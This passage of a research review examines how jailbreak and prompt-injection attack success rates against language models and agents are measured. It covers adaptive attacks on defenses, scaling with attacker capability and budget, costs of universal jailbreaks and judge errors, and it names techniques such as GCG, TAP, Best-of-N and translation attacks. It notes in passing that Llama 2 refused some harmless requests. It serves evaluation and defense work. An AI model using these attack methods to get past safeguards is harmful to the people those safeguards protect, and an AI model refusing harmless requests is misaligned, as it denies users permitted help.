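Some evaluators have responded by building the adaptation into the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends AgentDojo with a language model that rewrites each injection for the system under test. The model has six rounds of rewriting, and its only feedback is how often each version succeeded. This attacker is much weaker than the one in the 12-defense study, but researchers can run it on a new defense without recruiting experts.

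The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, across 389 combinations of user task and attack goal. The last column shows the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack. DRIFT, Progent, ROPE and CaMeL restrict the agent's actions, and the other three filter the text it reads.

| Defense | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
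| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard is level with CaMeL and 8 points ahead of Progent under the fixed attack, but 28 points behind CaMeL and 20 behind Progent under AutoDojo. Both columns use the same model and tasks, so the weak fixed attack reversed the order of PIGuard and Progent, as weak attacks did for many image defenses.

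Some AutoDojo figures are lower than those for the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be new, so the program couldn't reuse an old one that worked better. A real attacker could reuse it, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of the risk. Trying both attacks on every case and counting a success if either works would give a higher figure still. AutoAttack uses the same worst-case rule.

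Defenses that restrict an agent's actions did best, but the 12-defense study hadn't tested any of them. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore apply only to defenses that change the prompt, retrain the model or inspect text.

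The restrictions can greatly reduce the share of tasks the agent completes. With CaMeL, the agent completed 26.3% of its users' tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defense. Progent lowered the completion rate by only 3.5 percentage points on these tasks, but on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it lowered the rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. An agent that does almost nothing is easy to protect, so the ASR means little without the completion rate.

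Ma and colleagues also found that filters worked less well when the user's request was vague. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole task and 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document. The second group contained only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with other filters. An average over all tasks can therefore hide the cases where a filter works worst.

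Adaptive attacks aren't always strong. With the same number of trials, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks reached an ASR of 5.7% against DataFilter, compared with 12.6% for the fixed attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo, though the earlier attacks normally use more trials. More information didn't always help either. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, its ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker optimized for getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow.

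Two adaptive evaluations of the same defense can give very different results. The attack success rate against PIGuard was 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 12-defense study and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash under AutoDojo. The models, tasks and attackers all differed, so we can't determine how much each contributed to the gap.

Other comparisons also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap is often smaller than in the 12-defense study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each defense. Averaged over the defenses, the attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

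*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) also used adaptive attacks to test defenses, in this case for agents that browse websites and can be misled by what a page displays. One type of agent sees only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both types, averaged over 10 defenses for the first and 11 for the second.

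That average exaggerates the effect of adapting the attack. The attacks on the benchmark's fixed pages already succeeded 78% and 81% of the time, and most of the defenses barely reduced the ASR. The large increases came from a few defenses that had looked effective. For SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, the ASR rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on the agent that also receives the list of page elements.

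Several of the defenses had stopped nearly all attacks from an older benchmark, whose pages contained the malicious request in plain view. Hiding the request in a new set of fixed pages defeated most of the defenses before any attacks were adapted to them. A new fixed test can therefore expose a defense that has overfitted to an old one, but later defenses can overfit to the new test too.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. For the agent that receives page elements, the attack success rate fell from 87.0% to 0%, but the detector's false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The 87.0% was measured on the fixed pages, so the 0% appears to have been measured on them too. If so, it reflects resistance to the attack used in training, and a new adaptive search might still get past the retrained detector.

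## How attack success changes with the attacker's capability and budget

To find out how much a result like PIGuard's depends on the attacker, researchers have to keep the target fixed and change only who attacks it or how much effort the attacker spends. Recent studies of language models have varied both, and changing either can shift the measured ASR enough to change which of two models appears more robust.

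### Stronger attackers, stronger targets

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers, so they could measure the capability of attackers and targets with the same test. They chose MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to psychology. They ran over 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. Models with safety training often refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first removed that training from the attackers. For each pair, they took the highest ASR that any of up to four published attack methods achieved on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request.

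An attacker's average ASR rose almost in a straight line with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest ASR any attacker reached against a target fell as the target's score rose, slowly up to the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62 and quickly beyond it. A curve fitted to this trend explained 83% of the variation between targets, after the researchers left out four that didn't fit.

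They then modeled each target separately. The logit function stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a straight line on the new scale never predicts a success rate below 0% or above 100%:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k · gap + b

The slope k sets how strongly success depends on the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target have the same score. For forecasts, Panfilov and colleagues use k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which they describe as the median line. With these values, the predicted ASR at a gap of zero is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or 31%. The table applies the same formula to other scores.

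| Attacker's score | Target scores 0.50 | Target scores 0.62 | Target scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 51% | 31% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 68% | 31% |

Suppose a developer releases three models, scoring 0.50, 0.62 and 0.80, and tests each with the attacker that scores 0.62. The ASR falls from 51% against the first model to 9% against the last, and the developer might credit its safety work. But an attacker that scored 0.80 would still succeed against the newest model 31% of the time. Later models will therefore look safer against a fixed attacker even if stronger attackers can still break them. Released models also become easier to break as attackers improve. The ASR against the middle model rises from 31% to 68% when the attacker's score rises from 0.62 to 0.80, although the model hasn't changed.

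### How far to trust the formula

The ASR levels in the table are much less certain than the directions of change. Panfilov and colleagues also list the fitted b for each target. Without the same four outliers, the median b is 1.23 instead of −0.79, which would make the ASR 77% instead of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. The values range from −4.15 for Llama-2-7B to 2.98 for Qwen-2.5-32B, which would give these two models ASRs of about 2% and 95% against equally capable attackers.

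On the logit scale, the line explained 64% of the variation in each target's ASR on average. It explained 81% for the targets that fit best but only 47% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the most capable. No attacker in the study scored as high as these two, so the data for them cover only the part of the curve where the attacker is weaker than the target.

The four outliers were the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, all much more robust than their exam scores predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it too quick to refuse requests, sometimes even harmless ones, and that Llama-3-8B had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Exam scores evidently don't measure how much safety training a target has had.

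A model's exam score is an imperfect measure of its skill at attacking other models. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. This may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, though the correlation doesn't prove it. A weak model trained specifically to attack others could also do much better than its exam score suggests.

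These limits matter for the paper's main forecast, that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast treats a person as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. But people learn from each other and invent new methods, and a better method lets the same attacker succeed against more capable targets. A single score also can't represent a large and varied group of attackers, like the participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

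Other evidence suggests that capability itself does not protect a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models with expert attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies (2025) reported that capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the improvement in some models to effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The two results can both be correct, because Panfilov and colleagues mostly tested weaker automated attackers. But developers that rely on capability alone to protect their models may not stop experts.

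### Risk plotted against computing cost

An attacker with a larger budget, such as more attempts, can also succeed more often. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that complies on the tenth attempt. An evaluation that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

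They therefore measure each attack's computation in arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 2NL operations. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations, or 2 TFLOPs, to process 250 tokens. The total also includes the operations needed to run any other models the attack uses and to compute gradients.

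For each limit λ on the number of attack steps, up to 10, they record R(λ), the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and C(λ), the average computation spent per request. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. The compute needed for 50% risk is the cost at which the curve first reaches one half:

C₅₀ = min over λ of { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

C₅₀, the compute an attack needs to reach 50% risk, is infinite if the attack never reaches that level within the limit. It can distinguish between results that have the same attack success rate (ASR). All three attacks tested on the base version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, which had no safety training, reached an ASR of 100%. But the gradient-based attack needed 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk, while ready-made templates needed 9.2.

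### Which Qwen3 model is safer?

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training. The table gives their results on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, with C₅₀ in TFLOPs.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, SafeRL | C₅₀, Qwen3-4B | C₅₀, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% | infinite | 189.0 |
| Iterative rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
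| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Safety training appears to have almost doubled the attack success rate under the gradient-based attack, but to have lowered it by 23 percentage points under iterative rewriting, in which another model revises each failed attempt. Two evaluators who each ran a different one of these attacks would therefore reach opposite conclusions about safety training. Measuring cost doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the effect of safety training on C₅₀ also reverses between the two attacks.

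The other rows help explain the reversal. The gradient-based attack requires the model's weights, and anyone who has them can also use the other two attacks. Iterative rewriting succeeded on 98% of requests to Qwen3-4B, so the gradient-based attack's 36% understates that model's vulnerability by at least 62 points. On SafeRL the best attack succeeded on 83%, so the gradient-based attack's 67% is at least 16 points too low. These gaps are lower bounds on obscurity, calculated as Uesato and colleagues did for image defenses. The gradient-based attack made Qwen3-4B look safer than SafeRL because it missed far more of Qwen3-4B's weaknesses.

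The best attack on each model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% on Qwen3-4B and 83% on SafeRL. These figures favor SafeRL, but they are only lower bounds on the true ASR, which could be anywhere from 98% to 100% for Qwen3-4B and from 83% to 100% for SafeRL. Safety training may therefore have lowered the true ASR by as much as 17 points or raised it by as much as 2. The template attack needed the smallest budget to reach 50% risk on either model, and safety training raised that budget by only 16%.

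Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute SafeRL's weakness to its training, which used attacks written in natural language, while gradient-based attacks find strings that no person would write. If they are right, SafeRL failed in the same way as an image network trained against one attack and broken by another. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, though. The gradient-based attack also took only ten steps on each model, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap between the models.

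### What the attacker has to pay for

Counting operations can make a larger model look more resistant because each step of an attack on it takes more computation. The gradient-based attack's C₅₀ was 20 times higher for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than for the 0.5-billion one, which Ehghaghi and colleagues present as greater resistance. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model, and the attack needed only slightly more steps. If the attacker reaches the model through a company's website, the company does most of this computing.

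*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody outside the company running a closed model can count the model's operations exactly. It proposes counting calls to the target model instead. Every attack on a closed model must make these calls, anyone can count them, and too many may lead the company to block the account. The paper tests 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request.

Which of two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B looked stronger depended on the number of calls. TAP uses another model to guide its search, while Best-of-N repeatedly tries random variations of the request. After five calls, TAP had the higher success rate, 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%.

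Their results also show that the choice of attack can change which model looks safer, even with the same limit of 100 calls. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 71.0% of those to one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so GPT-4o looked safer. TAP succeeded on 85.0% and 22.5%, respectively, so the gpt-oss model looked much safer. The strongest attack, ReNeLLM, had almost the same success rate on both, at 98.5% and 97.0%. Equal budgets make attacks easier to compare, but they don't ensure that an attack is equally effective against every model.

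ReNeLLM also shows why a single measure of budget may not be enough. It averaged 3.9 calls to the target per request across five models, but it often called its own attacking model many times before each call to the target. An attacker who fears being blocked would accept those extra calls, while one short of computing power might prefer Best-of-N, which needs no second model.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

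Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. SABER estimates the attack success rate after N attempts (ASR@N) from a smaller number of attempts, n.

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability θ. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N. Some requests are much easier than others, so θ varies, and Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the chance of failure over this distribution gives, for large N:

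ASR@N ≈ 1 − [ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) ] · N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that the attack still hasn't broken therefore shrinks as a power of N, and faster when α is larger. The fraction in front is the same for n and N, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

The evaluator estimates α from how many of the n attempts succeeded for each request. If the ASR after 100 attempts is 80% and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 92%.

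Feng and colleagues checked such estimates on 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. SABER's predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by an average of 12.04 points. This method counts a request as unbreakable if all 100 attempts fail, although an attack with a 1-in-500 chance of success per attempt would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts.

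The same formula can be turned around to ask how many attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues call this number Budget@τ, where τ is the target ASR:

Budget@τ ≈ n · [ (1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ) ]^(1/α)

In the example above, reaching 95% would take 100 × 4^2.5 = 3,200 attempts. In the three reported cases, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. But Budget@τ can be very sensitive to α. If α were 0.3 instead of 0.4 in the example, reaching 95% would take about 10,200 attempts.

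The beta distribution passed a statistical test in 9 of the 12 combinations. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates of the ASR, which make a model look safer than it is. The basic formula assumes that every request eventually succeeds. If some never do, the ASR levels off below 100%, and a high target may be impossible to reach with any budget. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this case.

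Extrapolating further is riskier. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the ASR did not follow a fixed power law in tests of up to about 10,000 attempts on medium-sized open-weight models. SABER's main test extrapolated by only a factor of ten, so its small error there may not carry over to much larger budgets. SABER also predicts only what the same attack will achieve with more attempts, not the effect of a better attack.

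### Expert hours and dollars

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and says the second took 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse. Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

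Expert time includes the invention and trial and error that a count of operations leaves out, but it depends on the experts' skill. If AISI's team became more skilled between the two tests, the second model would have taken them even longer at their earlier skill level. The figure also covers only one kind of harm. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a smaller difference on SafeRL, where C₅₀ varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

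*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of requests in one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques on each model. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost for these models was above $14,200 in each field.

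Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that last amount if a universal jailbreak exists. But when every randomly sampled combination fails, we can only infer an upper limit on how common working combinations are in the pool sampled. The figure therefore applies to an attacker who searches that pool in the same way. The pool excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues describe as powerful but often more expensive.

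### Robustness as a work factor

In cryptography, the effort needed to break a system is its work factor. A cipher with a 128-bit key is secure because nobody has the computing power to try all 2¹²⁸ keys, although doing so would eventually reveal the right one. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge language models in the same way, by whether an attack is feasible for a realistic attacker. They conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, rather than try to make them impossible.

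This argument is stronger for language models than for image classifiers. Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness measure that doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has tried. The true ASR with unlimited resources meets that requirement, but it is probably too close to 100% for every model to help anyone choose between them. The difference between $58 and more than $14,200 can help with that choice, because a company that expects only casual misuse may accept a model that a well-funded team could break.

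Evaluators of image models already report robust accuracy at a stated perturbation limit, ε. Evaluators of language models could similarly state a limit on the attacker's computing power, calls to the model or expert hours. On this view, the attacker's influence on the result is part of what evaluators are trying to measure, so they should report a curve of attack success against budget for each type of attacker.

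The reply is that this confuses the attacker's budget with the evaluator's choice of attack. Let R*(B) be the highest ASR that any attack costing at most B could achieve:

R*(B) = max over attacks a with cost ≤ B of ASR(a)

R*(B) depends on the budget, as it should, but not on which attacks anyone happens to have tried. Evaluators can measure only the attacks they know about, so their curve may lie below R*(B) at every budget. A measured cost has the same problem as a measured distortion. It is an upper bound on the least cost, and a cheaper attack can lower it:

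least cost of any attack ≤ cost of the cheapest attack tried

This bound can be loose. An evaluator who ran only the gradient-based attack on Qwen3-4B would report an infinite C₅₀, although templates reached 50% risk with 21.2 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not use attacks adapted to each defense, and expect that such attacks would lower the measured compute requirements.

The dollar estimates depend just as much on how the attacker searches. An attacker who first tries each combination on eight requests and drops the failures pays 5 to 11 times less than one who tests every combination fully. Choosing combinations with expert help makes a larger difference. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) were universal, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided ones (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. Timm and colleagues found that adjusting the settings of their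 cost formula never changed the models' ranking, but every version relied on the same pool of techniques.

Cryptographers face this problem too, since they usually measure a cipher's work factor by the effort the best known attack requires. They trust a cipher mainly because many experts have studied its public design for years without finding an easier attack. Companies replace their language models every few months and keep many of their safeguards secret, so outsiders have had much less time and information to study them.

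An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak on many requests, whereas breaking one cryptographic key usually doesn't reveal the next. If the person who found the jailbreak publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it, so only the first attacker has to do the seven hours of expert work.

A low measured cost is still conclusive, because once someone has broken a model for $58, breaking it can't cost more than that unless the company changes the model or its safeguards. When the measured cost is high, someone may still find a cheaper attack, so the measurement's value depends on how hard people have looked for one.

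## When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on how many responses the evaluator collects and who judges whether a response is harmful. Two rates can therefore differ even if the attacks are equally effective or the models equally safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a comparison of two rates is meaningful, and argues that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

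### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. Statisticians call the three-year survival rate in the whole patient population the estimand, which is the quantity the trial is used to estimate. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the estimands would differ, and adding more patients would not make the comparison fair.

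An ASR is also an estimate. To define its estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, s, which settles whether a response to a request is really harmful;
- a distribution of harmful requests, which describes what attackers might ask for;
- conditions, such as the attacker's access to the model and the number of attempts.

The estimand, α, is the probability that the attack succeeds, according to s, on a request from this distribution under these conditions. In practice, the evaluator has to replace s with a judge (a person or a program) and the distribution with a list of test requests.

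Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to measure, are comparable and each ASR is a valid measurement of its estimand. The paper calls the first condition conceptual coherence. Confidence intervals don't establish either condition, because they account only for chance variation from sampling.

### One response against 392

The paper's main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, changes the model's settings but not the request. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the attack had an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request.

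For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and then generated a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the scoring program made only a modest difference, so the two estimands are roughly:

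α for Generation Exploitation = P(at least one of 392 responses succeeds)

α for GCG = P(the one response succeeds)

Suppose each response has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same attack would score 98% by one measure and 1% by the other, so the published figures can't show whether GCG is the better attack. A fairer test would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG tried and count a success if any of them worked.

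Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose the ASR is 20% after one try. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is still 20% after 49 tries. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, it rises to almost 100%.

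The same name can refer to different quantities. For attacks with several templates, some papers use "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single template, and others use it for the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds. Two templates that each succeed on a different half of the requests would score 50% under the first definition and 100% under the second. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a defender who sees only the best configuration's result may fix that weakness and miss requests on which other variants still succeed.

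### Repeating the plain request

When an attack gets many tries per request, its attack success rate (ASR) needs to be compared with that of a baseline that gets the same number. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models with about 50 tries per request, but their baseline sent each unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline had an ASR of 0.31 and the best jailbreak reached 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the baseline on this model with 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 0.83.

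The 0.83 comes from a different judge, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.88. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The 0.83 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but it suggests that simple repetition may do about as well as a sophisticated attack.

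Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and none succeeded. When they collected 100 responses per request, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The figure was about 42% based on an informal reading of the responses.

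They also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing the number of responses each was allowed. An attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, scored 32% with one response. With up to five responses each, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The rewriting attack also ran only one search in the second comparison, down from five separate searches in the first, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

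### When the judge is wrong

Two comparable estimands can still produce misleading ASRs if the judge makes mistakes. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per request, a share α of the attacks really succeed and a share 1 − α fail. Adding the responses that the judge counts from each group gives:

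expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below produce their results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

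System A looks 14 percentage points safer only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. If the error rates were the same on both, the formula would give:

difference in ASR = (TPR − FPR) · (difference in α)

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on every system, it would rank the systems correctly as long as its TPR exceeded its FPR, though the measured gap between them would shrink. A comparison therefore requires both using the same judge for every system and checking that its error rates are similar on each.

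An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But these rates have to be measured on responses that people have labeled, and may not apply to other responses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that their judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. With those error rates, even a perfectly safe model should have an ASR of about 37.9%. But the benchmark's average ASR was 11.08% for unaltered requests and 18.65% under attack, and putting 18.65% into the formula gives a negative α. The judge must have had very different error rates on the benchmark's responses, so the measured ones can't be used to correct the results.

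Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to compare systems. Such a comparison requires the judge's error rates to be similar across systems, and they concede that its errors may vary.

### Why judge error depends on the attack

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues used one to score an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under this judge, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% under their language-model judge, the lowest. In a check of 50 responses from Vicuna, 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

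More sophisticated judges also make mistakes that depend on the attack. Attacks that add meaningless strings may confuse the model into producing invented or incoherent answers, which some judges count as harmful. The judge in the Generation Exploitation study flagged responses that contained only a special marker, until the researchers filtered these out. Judges' mistakes also depend on the model being attacked. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

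Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent. If each request is tried 50 times and one flagged response counts as a success, the attack will appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even against a model that never gives a harmful response.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. Human labelers rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the random-variation attack Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction may be too large, because when the judge flags several responses to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful is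 higher than the chance that any given one is.

The paper also tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and their accuracy was only slightly better than chance. But every response had already passed one judge, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on a set that included refusals in Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, but its accuracy was as low as 45% on responses to direct requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

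A judge with high accuracy can also count many false successes. Mu tested six judges on 330 responses, of which 73 were real successes. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but 35% of the successes it counted were false. It also missed about a quarter of the real ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so its ASR would be about 26% instead of the true 22%, but they might not cancel on another attack.

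### The one-sided bound no longer holds

In Weng and colleagues' argument from 2018, a weak attack can only make an image classifier look too robust, because anyone can check a misclassified image against its correct label. With a fallible judge, the error can go either way:

expected ASR − α = FPR · (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) · α

A judge can count failed attacks as successes or miss real successes. When an attack rarely works, false successes usually outnumber missed ones, because there are many failures to misjudge and few successes to miss. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of requests, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The expected measured success rate is 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. This overstates what the attack achieved, and can overstate what the best possible attack would achieve. A weak attack still misses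 real weaknesses, but a lenient judge can add ones that don't exist, and the measured rate doesn't show which error is larger.

Judge errors also affect the standard remedy of combining several attacks. Each extra attack can add false successes, so the combined ASR can rise above the true one. An attack that uses the judge's scores to guide its search can make this worse by finding responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. False successes also make the resources needed to break a model look smaller than they are.

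If people correctly check every response flagged as a success, the number of confirmed successes can't exceed the number of requests that the model is really vulnerable to, so the ASR is again a lower bound. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand when they re-tested 12 defenses, so judge error is unlikely to explain the high ASRs they found. Checking is easier when success is an action, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account, than when it depends on how harmful a piece of text is.

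### Model rankings under different judges

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 attack prompts to seven models and scored the responses in several ways. One judge checked for refusal phrases and very short responses. Another, a language model, sorted responses into categories that included harmful and partly harmful. The table shows the ASR for five of the models.

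| Model | No refusal found | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks the most vulnerable of the seven models in the first column and the least vulnerable in the last. Much of its 40.8% ASR came from a programming error. The list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so the judge counted at least 49 of this model's refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. Removing those 49 lowers its ASR to 21.2%, below Mistral-7B's.

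The last two columns differ for another reason, which is that only one counts partial help as success. They estimate different quantities, so both could be correct. But the harmful-only figures are small, with one response for Llama-3.1-8B and seven for Phi-4-14B, so most of the order in that column could be due to chance. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated either judge against human labels, and they treat their rankings as provisional.

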